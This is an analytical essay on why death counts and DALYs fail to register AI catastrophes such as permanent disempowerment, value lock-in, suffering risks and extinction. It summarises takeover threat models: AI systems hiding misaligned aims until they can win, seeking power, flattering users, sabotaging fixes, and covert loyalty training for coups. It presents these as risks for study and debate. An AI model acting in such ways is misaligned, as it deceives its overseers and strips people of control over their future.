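# AI catastrophe outcomes that deaths and DALYs cannot represent

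## How deaths and DALYs are counted and used to rank problems

Burden-based ranking orders problems, or research on them, by the deaths or lost years of healthy life that the problems cause. The World Health Organization and many public health agencies compare diseases this way. An analyst can apply the same method to a risk from artificial intelligence by estimating how many people a catastrophe would kill or injure, multiplying by its probability, and comparing the result with the burden of diseases such as malaria and heart disease. The method works reasonably well for a catastrophe such as a pandemic that someone starts with an AI system's help, because the harm consists of illness and death. But some of the outcomes that people who study AI risk fear most involve other kinds of harm. Humans could permanently lose control of their future while staying perfectly healthy, or most of the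 victims could be computer programs, if computer programs can suffer.

The usual unit for these rankings is the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY. One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to early death or poor health. *The evolution of the disability-adjusted life year (DALY)* (Chen, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2015) traces the unit to the World Bank's 1993 *World Development Report*. Earlier estimates of the world's disease burden relied on mortality, partly because deaths are easy to count. But a death count gives the death of a five-year-old the same weight as that of a ninety-five-year-old, and it leaves out nonfatal illness, such as thirty years of severe depression.

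### The two parts of a DALY

The formula is short:

DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability

Years of life lost are the part of the DALY total that comes from dying early. For a population, they equal the number of deaths times the average number of years those people could still have expected to live. Years lived with disability are the part that comes from living in less than full health. They equal the number of people with a condition times its disability weight, which runs from 0 (full health) to 1 (as bad as being dead). "Disability" here means any loss of health, including a week of flu.

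The simplest standard that Chen and colleagues describe for measuring years of life lost is a fixed target age, such as 80. By that standard, a woman who dies of a heart attack at 40 loses 40 years, so her death adds 40 DALYs, all of them years of life lost. Moderate multiple sclerosis has a weight of 0.463, so each year with it counts as 0.463 of a healthy year lost. A man who develops it at 40 and lives to 80 therefore adds 18.5 DALYs, all of them years lived with disability. If the disease kills him at 60 instead, his 20 years of illness add 9.3 DALYs and the 20 years of life lost add 20, for a total of 29.3.

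These sums depend heavily on the choice of 80. With that fixed target, a woman who dies at 85 adds nothing to the total. The Global Burden of Disease study, the international project behind the best-known DALY figures, avoids this by using a table of remaining life expectancy at every age. According to *The burden of brain disorders in Norway*, the table follows the longest life expectancy observed in any population of more than 5 million. An 85-year-old's death therefore still counts for some years, and a death at 40 counts the same in a poor country as in a rich one.

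Deaths and illnesses also enter the total at different times. A death adds all of its lost years to the total for the year in which it happens. For illness, the study has since its 2010 edition multiplied the number of people who currently have a condition by its weight, as *Quantifying burden of disease to support public health policy in Belgium* explains. The older method multiplied the number of new cases by both the weight and the expected duration. So the man with multiple sclerosis adds 0.463 for each year that he is alive and researchers do the count.

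A person also cannot lose more than one year of healthy life per year. Chen and colleagues give the example of someone with two conditions, weighted 0.8 and 0.5. Adding the weights would give 1.3, which is over the limit of 1. The Global Burden of Disease study instead multiplies the fractions of health that each condition leaves. The first condition leaves 0.2 of full health, the second halves that to 0.1, and the combined weight is 0.9.

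### Where the disability weights come from

The weight of 0.463 comes from surveys, since a doctor cannot measure it in a patient. In the 1990s small groups of health professionals set the weights, and critics objected that such a panel should not decide for everyone else how bad an illness is. For the 2010 edition, Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012), in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, surveyed the general public. They ran household surveys in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States and an open web survey, with about 30,000 respondents altogether. Most of the survey gave respondents short descriptions of two imaginary people and asked which was healthier, without requiring them to give a number.

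The weights are calculated from how often respondents agree. The more they agree on which of two people is healthier, the further apart the two conditions must be in severity. A statistical model (a probit regression) converts the frequency of each answer into distances between conditions on a severity scale. These distances don't give the scale fixed endpoints, so some web respondents also compared the benefits of health programmes, such as one that saves lives and one that prevents an illness. If people judge that preventing 2,000 cases of a lifelong condition does as much good as preventing 1,000 deaths, each case counts as half as bad as a death, and the condition gets a weight of 0.5.

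The scale of health loss runs from 0 for full health to 1 for death. Without death on the scale, analysts would have no grounds for adding a year of illness to a year of lost life.

Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues (2015), in *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study*, added 30,660 respondents from four European countries and published weights for 235 health states. The weights range from 0.003 for mildly impaired distance vision to 0.778 for acute schizophrenia, and half are below 0.128. People who saw the same pair twice gave the same answer only 71 percent of the time, but the averages are much steadier. In the 2012 study, each survey's results correlated with the pooled results at 0.9 or higher, except in Bangladesh, where the figure was 0.75.

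Disability weights are given to three decimal places, but they can change several-fold when a health state is described differently. The weight for complete hearing loss rose from 0.033 to 0.215 when the researchers added a mention of trouble communicating and relating to other people. The weight for a treated spinal cord injury below the neck rose from 0.047 to 0.296 after the new description included incontinence. *Headache disorders and the Global Burden of Disease study* objects that the migraine weight, 0.441, rests on a short lay description with a tight word limit and no room for subjective terms. *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health* points to a household survey in Cape Town whose weights differed significantly from the Global Burden of Disease study's universal set. These problems matter for deciding whether migraine should rank above back pain, but they are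 secondary for AI catastrophe, because rewording cannot produce a weight for something missing from the list of health states.

### The 2023 totals and the argument from burden

The latest figures come from the GBD 2023 Disease and Injury and Risk Factor Collaborators (2025), in *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors*. They put the world's loss in 2023 at 2.80 billion DALYs, with a 95 percent uncertainty interval from 2.57 to 3.08 billion. Early death accounts for 1.81 billion of these and poor health for 990 million. The five largest causes were:

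| Cause | DALYs in 2023 | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Ischaemic heart disease | 193 million | 6.9% |
| Neonatal disorders | 170 million | 6.1% |
| Stroke | 157 million | 5.6% |
| Lower respiratory infections | 98.7 million | 3.5% |
| Diabetes | 90.2 million | 3.2% |

Further down the list the effect of counting illness shows up clearly. Low back pain, to which the study attributes no deaths, stands at 70.4 million DALYs, above malaria at 51.6 million. (The order is shaky, because the interval for malaria runs from 21.4 to 94.4 million.)

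Arguments about research budgets often compare shares like these with shares of money. If heart disease causes 6.9 percent of the burden but receives 3 percent of a funder's grants, its advocates can complain, with some justification, that it is underfunded. But this comparison leaves out what another dollar would achieve. A disease with a large burden may have no promising research to fund, and one with a small burden may have it only because treatment already holds it down. To estimate what more money would achieve, health economists compare the DALYs that each intervention would avert for its cost. Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* that the DALY's developers meant it to measure both the burden of disease and the benefits of health interventions.

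The DALY's designers meant it to measure health. Murray (1994), in *Quantifying the burden of disease*, lays out the four social choices behind the original version: how many years of life are lost to a death at each age, how much a year is worth at different ages, how to compare time in illness with time lost to death, and how steeply to discount the future. (The Global Burden of Disease study later dropped both the age weights and the discounting.) All four are choices about how to value health and time. The designers never set out to measure political freedom or the fate of humanity in a thousand years, so it would be odd to blame them for leaving these out. A ranking of health losses becomes misleading when someone reads it as a ranking of everything that can go wrong.

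### Four assumptions behind the count

The first assumption is that only health counts. In 2012, Salomon and colleagues explicitly distinguished health loss from welfare loss, which includes everything that makes a life go worse, and asked respondents only about health. They did this because an illness's effect on welfare depends on insurance, support from other people and what the person wants from life, so a measure of health loss is more likely to mean the same thing in Lima and in rural Bangladesh. But this choice makes some large harms count for less or not at all. The weight for blindness fell from 0.60 in an earlier set to about 0.20, and the researchers suspect that the switch from welfare to health explains part of the drop. A political prisoner's loss of freedom adds nothing to the total, though any depression or tuberculosis he develops in prison does.

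Second, the count has no room for a state worse than death, meaning a condition so bad that each year in it should count as less than zero. This follows from the method, whatever the respondents happen to believe. The last step in calculating the weights passes every value through an inverse-logit function, which can only return numbers between 0 and 1. If every respondent thought some form of torture worse than being dead, the published weight would still come out below 1. (The quality-adjusted life year, a related unit common in richer countries, does allow negative values.)

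DALYs count only losses to humans who have been born. Years of life lost are calculated from the number of people who died, and years lived with disability from the number of people living with a condition. Someone who never comes into existence belongs to neither group. Infertility, for example, carries a weight of 0.008 for the person who cannot have a child, but the calculation includes no loss for the child. The standard count also excludes stillbirths, animals and any computer systems that might have experiences.

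The fourth assumption concerns time. The study counts burden year by year and adds nothing extra when a loss is permanent. In 2013, Salomon and colleagues tested whether duration affects how severe people judge a condition to be. Some respondents imagined that both conditions in a pair would last a week, and others that both would last a lifetime. The two sets of results correlated at 0.981, so for ordinary illness one weight can serve for short and long cases. A lifelong condition still adds more to the total than a short one because it is counted again each year.

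In the study's charts, global DALYs from injuries show a bump in 1994 that the GBD 2023 collaborators attribute largely to the genocide in Rwanda. The bump includes all the years of life the victims lost, but by design it leaves out the destruction of communities and what the survivors' country might otherwise have become. If humans went extinct, total DALYs would be enormous in the final year and then zero in every year after that, which is the best possible score, because nobody would be left to fall ill.

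### Catastrophes that need not kill anyone

Permanence is central to the idea of an existential catastrophe. In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom singled out risks of outcomes that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. "Potential" here means everything humanity could still become or achieve, however long it lasts. Besides extinction, Ord includes a collapse of civilisation from which humanity never recovers and a dystopia from which it never escapes. People go on living in both of these cases. The DALY formula has no term for lost potential, so an event can fully meet Ord's definition and add very little to the count.

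Four possible outcomes of advanced AI are hard to count in deaths or DALYs. In permanent disempowerment, humans survive but permanently lose meaningful influence over their future, perhaps after an AI takeover, in which AI systems that do not share human aims gain effectively all power. In value lock-in, one set of values, rulers or institutions becomes so entrenched that it lasts for a very long time. A suffering risk is the risk of suffering on a far larger scale than any so far, possibly among digital minds, which are computer systems that have experiences, if such systems are possible. The fourth outcome is that future people are never born because humanity has died out.

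Deaths and DALYs fail to capture these outcomes for different reasons. Disempowerment can happen without harming anyone's health. Lock-in is bad mostly because it lasts so long, but a yearly tally gives it no more weight in its first year than a bad government that loses the next election. Disability weights cannot exceed 1, so a year of extreme suffering never counts for more than a year lost to death. Suffering in digital minds is not counted at all, and the DALY formula assigns no lost years to people who are never born.

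The four outcomes can overlap, since a locked-in regime might also cause suffering on a huge scale. Not all of them are existential catastrophes by definition. Humanity could in principle flourish for a million years while running computer systems that suffer terribly. That would be a moral disaster, but it would leave humanity's potential intact in at least one sense.

### A yardstick: 320 billion DALYs

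Comparing these outcomes with mass death requires a figure for mass death. Suppose that a catastrophe kills all 8 billion people alive, and that each of them would otherwise have lived 40 more years in full health:

8 billion people × 40 years = 320 billion DALYs

That is about 114 times the world's total disease burden in 2023. An analyst who gave the event a 1 percent probability would enter an expected loss of 3.2 billion DALYs, somewhat more than the 375 diseases and injuries together caused that year.

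The figure is illustrative and uses 40 years because it is a round number. The Global Burden of Disease study's life table would give a larger total, since it assumes everyone has the longest life expectancy observed in any large population. The original 1990s method discounted future years at 3 percent. Under the discounting formula that Chen and colleagues reproduce, this reduces 40 years to about 23.3 and the total to roughly 186 billion, before any age weights.

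## Permanent loss of human control without mass death

The yardstick of 320 billion DALYs is based on everyone dying. In his 2022 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made one of the best-known arguments that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and it doesn't depend on everyone dying. His argument has six steps. Companies will become able to build powerful AI systems that plan and act on their own. They will have strong incentives to build them. Systems with the wrong aims will be much easier to build than safe ones, and will still look attractive enough to deploy. Some of these systems will seek power over people. They will end up with all of it, and humanity's loss of power will be an existential catastrophe.

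Carlsmith, following Ord, defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures human civilisation could realistically have. He thinks involuntary disempowerment would probably qualify, whether or not every human dies. But he makes this a separate step in his argument, so a reader can accept that AI systems will take over and still deny that it would be a catastrophe, as some people do. Ranking risks by DALYs settles this question before the arguments are considered, because it counts only health. On that measure, permanent disempowerment is exactly as bad as its effects on health, and those effects could be good.

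### How people could lose control without a takeover

In the usual takeover story, humans lose control abruptly. AI systems hide their aims until they are strong enough to win, then outmanoeuvre the people who could have stopped them. Such a takeover might well raise the DALY count, since people would probably fight back and many could die. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slower loss of control in which no AI system has to plot anything.

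Kulveit and colleagues begin with two reasons why institutions serve people. People steer institutions deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy, and institutions can't run without people. A government that lets its workers starve soon has little to tax, and if it turns on its soldiers' families, the soldiers may stop obeying. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence protects people more than elections do, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. The dependence ends if AI systems can do the work better and more cheaply.

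Humans could lose control of the economy if AI systems replace their labour. Around 60 percent of American GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP, so firms mostly make what people want with the help of people they pay. When AI systems do the work, people lose their wages, and much of the spending that guided what firms make disappears. Firms also come under pressure to let AI systems make the decisions, because a company that waits for a human to approve every investment loses to one that doesn't. Output could grow quickly throughout, but most of it might eventually go to building data centres that run calculations no human understands or has any use for.

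Culture has had a similar safeguard, because ideas need human hosts and an ideology that ruined its followers has tended to disappear with them. Once AI systems can write, spread and select ideas for themselves, a harmful ideology can survive without healthy believers. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder version, in which human culture flourishes but hardly matters. They compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose cultures remain marginal within modern states.

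States need their citizens to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and officials. The need for educated workers and willing taxpayers has pushed even autocracies to invest in their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues count this need among the reasons South Korea and Taiwan became democracies after two generations. Governments that live on oil revenue have less need to listen to their citizens. Much the same would be true of a government that lived on taxes from AI companies, and it could police the country with machines that never refuse an order.

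Society could use one institution to repair another. If wages disappear, for example, the state can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But Kulveit and colleagues think citizens would then depend for their income on a state that no longer depends on them. Likewise, a state that regulates AI-made culture to protect its citizens gains power over what they see and hear. AI companies can also spend their profits on lobbying and advertising against any restriction, and a country that restricts AI anyway may fall behind countries that don't.

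Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss would be permanent because past regimes that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed only because they ran on human effort. An automated state could fail its people and keep running, and they would already have lost the ability to change it through strikes, votes or revolts. The claim of permanence is the least secure part of the argument. Kulveit and colleagues show that many incentives push toward loss of human control, but they don't measure how strong those incentives are or how strong the resistance to them would be.

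A later paper, *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), tries to make the mechanism more specific by describing how ordinary administration could disempower people without anyone intending it. In its account, once AI systems allocate resources at machine speed, a committee that takes three weeks to deliberate looks like an expensive bottleneck, and an institution that wants to save money has a good reason to abolish it.

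How much of the harm from a permanent loss of control DALYs would capture depends on how badly people fare. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In the absolute kind, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until some can no longer afford food, and DALYs would count the resulting malnutrition and early deaths. They think this could plausibly end in extinction. In the relative kind, people stay rich and safe, with less crime and better public services than today, and lose only their influence. Kulveit and colleagues write that this would be "an enormous loss of human potential" even if nobody's quality of life fell below its present level, but the DALY formula has no term for that loss.

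### A healthy but powerless world

Suppose that AI administrators run the hospitals, water supply, food system and medical research so well that they halve the burden of disease. Suppose also that no election, court or strike can ever overrule or replace them.

The 2023 burden was 2.80 billion DALYs, so the analyst records a fall of 1.4 billion DALYs a year. That would be a record health gain, about 27 times the whole burden of malaria. Over 229 years at the same rate, the gain would total 320 billion DALYs, as many as would be lost if everyone alive were killed. Judged by these figures alone, an earlier takeover would be better.

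Losing control might also make people ill, and this part the analyst can count. Suppose that all 8 billion people respond by becoming mildly depressed and stay that way all year round. The Global Burden of Disease study gives a mild episode of depression a weight of 0.145:

8 billion people × 0.145 = 1.16 billion DALYs a year

The world would still have 240 million fewer DALYs. The actual reduction would be slightly larger, because depression adds less to the total for people who already have another illness. About 3.5 billion people would need to have moderate depression, which has a disability weight of 0.396, to cancel the gain.

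Deaths and DALYs would also reflect unrest. A failed uprising that killed 10 million people, each with 40 years left to live, would add 400 million DALYs. It would be one of the bloodiest revolts in history, but it would offset less than a third of one year's gain, and the figures would recover afterwards.

The administrators could improve the figures further by treating the depression and preventing the uprising. Kulveit and colleagues mention drugs that make it easy to stay in pleasant mental states and surveillance good enough to stop unrest before it starts. A population on such drugs has fewer DALYs than one that is miserable about having lost its vote, even though the miserable population understands its situation better.

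The DALY's failure to count loss of control could matter inside an AI system, even if nobody would use DALYs to judge a constitution. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that it could still be rational for a single AI system with a correctly specified goal of human welfare to leave people with formal authority but no real power to overrule it. This could happen without competition between systems, because a welfare goal gives so little weight to that loss. A goal of minimising DALYs would give it no weight at all. A human veto that delays a vaccination campaign by a month adds DALYs, but abolishing the veto adds none unless somebody's health suffers as a result.

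### What people would have lost

If everyone in this world is healthy, it isn't obvious what has gone wrong. People who think something has gone wrong give at least four different explanations, which don't all apply to the same cases.

The most practical answer is that control protects people from later harm. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy with a reasonably free press has ever had a major famine, since a government that must face voters and newspapers has strong reasons to prevent one. People who can't replace their rulers have no such protection if the rulers change their minds. This loss is the easiest to convert into DALYs, because it is a risk of ordinary death and illness. If the chance that the administrators let everyone die is above about 0.44 percent a year, the expected loss in the first year exceeds the health gain. A table of last year's burden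 would show only that gain, while an analyst who included future risk could report the powerless world as much worse overall. The analyst would first need to estimate how far anyone can trust the administrators.

In *Republicanism* (1997), the political philosopher Philip Pettit argued that a person is unfree when someone else has the power to interfere in their choices at will, even if that power is never used. He called this condition domination. A slave with a kind master may never be whipped, but he lives as he likes only as long as the master allows it, and he has reason to watch the master's mood. Pettit was writing about people and the institutions they run. Applied to AI, his account implies that everyone in the healthy world is unfree from the first day, whether or not any harm follows. The account fits a single AI administration better than it fits the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues,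 where power gradually passes to markets and procedures and there may be no identifiable master.

A third answer is that governing ourselves is worth something even when we do it badly. Suppose a 40-year-old woman's parents still choose her job, her flat and her friends. They choose well, and they have signed a contract limiting how far they can interfere. She has some protection against abuse, and perhaps even against domination, but she still isn't running her own life. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, makes this complaint about humanity as a whole. She describes a future in which people live comfortably in a civilisation whose direction they no longer decide, and asks what democracy would mean there.

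Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, gives a smaller example of the same worry. A friend of his asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to improve the tool-assisted speedrun of *Pokémon Blue*, a game the friend had never speedrun. After a couple of days of prompting, the friend had a real world record, but it is hard to say what he himself had achieved.

The last answer, which underlies Carlsmith's definition, is the loss of what people would have made of the future. If humans would have built something wonderful over the next million years, and the AI systems instead spend those years on calculations nobody values, then nearly everything that could have been good about the future is lost. This could be by far the largest of the four losses, but it is also the most speculative, because its size depends on what humans would have done and what the AI systems do instead. If the AI systems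 build something just as good, there is no loss of this kind, though Pettit's objection still applies.

### Doubts about the mechanism

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes, contains the most detailed criticism of the 2025 paper. Its author spent a couple of days on the notes and labels them very rough, but the economic objection is serious. The objection is that wages may well vanish, but income from property won't, and humans own the property. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners. If they do earn wages, companies can run so many copies that competition drives the pay down to the cost of computing, or governments can tax the earnings at more than 50% and give the money to people. The notes object to the cultural argument on the same grounds. As long as humans have the money, they decide which films and companions sell, however many of them AI systems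 make.

The critic also finds it hard to see how the last few powerful people would lose control. There are perhaps a few dozen leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies. If their AI systems are honest, they will get plenty of warning that they are about to lose control, and a group that small ought to be able to agree to prevent it. The critic therefore expects a few humans to remain in charge, which is a different danger with its own literature. The critic guesses that either this outcome or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI is about ten times as likely as well-aligned systems disempowering everyone.

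This is a good objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but it is much less reassuring for a bus driver in Lagos who owns no shares. She loses her bargaining power whether the administrators answer to a few billionaires or to nobody, and her DALYs are the same in both cases.

In the same notes, the critic tries to make the strongest version of the opposing case, and found it more convincing than expected. In this scenario, about 20 leading AI companies are spread over several rival blocs. Their systems don't seek power, but they don't quite represent their users' interests either. Customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down the long-term risks, so those sell. More and more resources go to projects the AI systems happen to favour, and people find reasons to approve, such as that it isn't their place to judge an AI that wants to make paperclips. Some investors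 see what is happening and try to hold on to their share, but there are fewer of them every year.

The main dispute is whether this could last. AI systems would have to stay somewhat misaligned for years, even though companies will have millions of them working to fix the misalignment. The critic suspects this state is unstable, because the systems would be either aligned enough to help fix their own faults or misaligned enough to sabotage the fixes, which would lead to an ordinary takeover. But the critic also allows that people might know how to build truthful AI systems and mostly prefer not to buy them. The technical argument doesn't rule this out, and people's existing taste in news and advice makes it fairly plausible.

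The critic also argues that work on gradual disempowerment can wait, because a slow problem gives people time to respond, and once it has started they will understand it much better and may have capable AI systems to help. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that people lose the tools for responding as the problem develops. Both could be right at different stages. Early on, a parliament can still tax AI companies and require human judges. It is hard to know when it is about to become too late, which is one reason Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking measures such as the AI share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

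Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives a sociological objection to the argument. He says almost all the feedback in it runs one way, with each loss of influence leading to another and people hardly reacting. But people have reacted a great deal in the past. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and the Writers Guild of America went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise. Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI so differently that they are unlikely to follow the same path.

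Jedlička argues persuasively that the slide into disempowerment would not be smooth. It is less clear that people would win, since by his own account the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and the machines stayed. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt, but expect AI-run surveillance and autonomous weapons to make it much harder. If Jedlička is right, the path to disempowerment probably involves more violence than the 2025 paper suggests. DALYs would then reflect more of the transition, because an analyst can count the dead on both sides of a war over AI, but the count would not depend on which side went on to govern.

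### Doubts that it would be a loss

Even if the mechanism works, one can question how much control most people had to lose. A garment worker in an autocracy has no meaningful vote and little say at work. If AI administrators replace the officials who ignore her and halve her risk of disease, she may reasonably prefer the administrators. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* argues that the theory assumes institutions already serve people well enough to correct themselves, and that if this assumption is wrong, everything built on it must be reconsidered. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that today's institutions are "fairly aligned" with what people want, and say they don't mean that the institutions are just.

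This objection most weakens the idea that the loss of self-government is itself the catastrophe, because people can't lose what they never had. The best reply is that the garment worker does have some power to lose. Her government still needs people like her to work and obey, and governments that need their people sometimes have to give way to them. A worker in South Korea in 1960 had little power, but her grandchildren could vote. Permanent disempowerment would take that prospect from the garment worker's grandchildren. But this reply depends heavily on the disempowerment being permanent, which is what Kulveit and colleagues have most trouble establishing. If the AI administration might fall or reform in 60 years, the worker gives up much less by accepting it.

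Others think rule by a good AI would make nearly everyone better off. The critic of the 2025 paper writes that humans are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that refusing to hand over decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. In 2026 this position became known as handoverism and drew a lot of hostile attention. Teslo describes talking to someone at a large AI company who expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. It wasn't his preferred outcome, but he thought it much better than everyone dying. She also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's once people were convinced it was fully aligned.

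It is uncertain how many people support handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites an estimate by Teslo that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community does, and says that the general public strongly dislikes the idea. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected handover in late November. Williams doubts his sincerity, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements. Mowshowitz is more troubled by the lack of alternatives. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, wants humans to keep control with the help of AI monitoring, but agrees that the current path doesn't lead to that outcome. Every other plan Mowshowitz knows of seems to him unstable or at least as bad as handover, except not building superintelligent AI.

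Part of this dispute comes from using one word for both delegating decisions and losing control. A patient who lets a surgeon decide how to operate has delegated a decision, but she keeps control as long as she can refuse the operation or find another surgeon. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, makes a similar distinction. It treats deferring to a chatbot as disempowering when, for example, it leaves someone with a distorted picture of reality or value judgments that aren't really their own, but not in itself. Likewise, a society that lets AI systems run its hospitals and can remove them next year has not lost control in the sense that matters here.

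The difficult case is a handover that nobody can reverse. If control matters only as protection, such a handover is acceptable when people can be nearly certain that the AI will stay benevolent, and Teslo doubts that they could ever establish this. By Pettit's standard, no amount of benevolence would make it acceptable. If what matters is how good the future is, an irreversible handover could be the best decision humans ever make. Carlsmith's wording partly allows for this, because the disempowerment he calls catastrophic is involuntary. But it would be strange to call a handover voluntary because one company's board had voted for it, when nearly all of the 8 billion people affected had no say.

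The most radical position is that humans needn't have a future at all if something better replaces them. Teslo discusses an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis that describes humanity as "a bootloader", the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main system. This view has a respectable argument behind it and need not be misanthropic. Parents expect their children to replace them, and most don't consider it a disaster if the children turn out wiser and more capable. Someone who values rich lives wherever they occur might likewise see AI systems as descendants, if those systems could have such lives and care about good things.

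One reply is that children don't usually take over while their parents are alive, healthy and opposed to it. People alive now have plans for themselves and their families, and a worthy successor doesn't compensate them for losing the power to carry those plans out. The other reply is that the successors might not be conscious. Kulveit and colleagues recall Nick Bostrom's image of a "Disneyland with no children", a civilisation full of technological marvels with nobody conscious to enjoy them. From outside, such a civilisation might look the same as one run by worthy successors, and nobody yet has a reliable test for telling the two apart.

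## Values or rulers fixed for the very long term

Humans could also lose control of their future to other humans. AI systems that reliably obey their owners would not take over, but they may make those owners impossible to remove. A dictator with obedient machines might rule for centuries. A constitution, a religion or a moral code might last just as long if machines enforced it. These are all forms of value lock-in, and most of the harm would come long after the single year that a table of DALYs covers.

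The fullest account of how this could happen is *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, and written by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They call a feature of the future locked in when uncertainty about its long-run outcome falls sharply. The philosopher William MacAskill prefers this definition in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) because it covers cases such as a dictator who could give up power but certainly never will.

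### What has ended regimes so far

Finnveden and colleagues list four things that have brought governments down or changed their values: foreign interference, the ageing and death of leaders, new technology, and rebellion. For example, Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because its enemies won a war, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, could remove all four. An institution that ran on AGI could then pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They argue mainly that this is feasible and say much less about how likely it is.

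A ruler with AGI could store a whole mind that understands his aims and ask it about each new case. A written text gives less guidance. The Bible, for example, doesn't mention gene editing, and its writers are no longer alive to ask. Digital copies also needn't decay. Suppose each copy of a file has a 1 percent chance of getting a particular bit wrong. If the system takes the majority reading of three copies, the chance of a wrong reading falls to about 1 in 3,400, and with five copies to about 1 in 100,000. This works only if the errors are independent, so the regime has to keep the copies far enough apart that one earthquake can't damage them all.

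Values can drift even if they are stored perfectly. An AI system that runs a country has to keep learning, and what it learns may change its aims. The regime can guard against this by keeping an untouched original and starting it up for important decisions. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could conjure the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what they meant. The regime could also start several copies of the original, give each one the same information in a different order, and check that they agree. If some argument reliably changed the copies' minds, a cautious regime could ban the argument or stop philosophy altogether. Finnveden and colleagues are less certain about preventing drift than about storage, but they think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate nearly all the drift it wanted to.

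A regime that runs on loyal AI systems no longer needs obedient soldiers, but it may still want to watch its citizens. Finnveden and colleagues consider giving every person an AI watcher. By their figures, computing power probably similar to or greater than a human brain's could be rented for $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching 8 billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. But the price of computation has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. At those rates, a thousandfold fall would take 12 to 39 years and would cut the annual cost to $700 billion, well below what governments now spend on their armed forces.

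A dominant regime probably wouldn't need to watch everyone so closely, since it would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power or escaping into space. Existing governments already benefit from cheaper surveillance. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes how AI has dramatically reduced the money and labour needed for mass surveillance, and how predictive policing based on that surveillance can treat protesters or whole ethnic minorities as suspects.

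Leaders also die, which has limited even the most secure dictatorships. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s training an AI system to imitate his personality, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. Longer life alone would probably change less than such copies would. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, presumably because something else usually removes dictators first.

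Children tend to disagree with their parents, and this too changes a society's values. MacAskill thinks future rulers may be able to choose what newly created people and AI systems want. He therefore expects a lasting dictatorship to look quite different from *The Handmaid's Tale*, where much of the population secretly dislikes the regime. Citizens designed to love their leader would not need to be watched, and they would tell a researcher that their lives were excellent.

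Values could also become fixed without a dictator. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which institutions influence users, users influence AI systems, and AI systems influence institutions. Change slows as the loop repeats, and users' values can converge on a consensus that is worse for most groups or even all of them. The model helps explain this kind of lock-in, but it can't show how strong the loop is in a real society.

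### How a small group could take power

Anyone who wants to rule permanently must first take power, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI would also make this easier. A traditional coup needs the cooperation of many people, including soldiers who may refuse orders, but AI systems that replaced those soldiers might not refuse. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, they failed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building.

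A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally, whatever the law requires. Someone at an AI company could act more quietly, by training systems that seem to serve their users but are secretly loyal to that person. Since AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, this loyalty might pass to later generations and eventually to systems the army uses. A small group could also have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design and political strategy. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and share the most powerful capabilities among several institutions.

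Three people died in the 1991 Soviet coup attempt. A coup by AI systems might kill nobody, and that year's DALY total would look normal.

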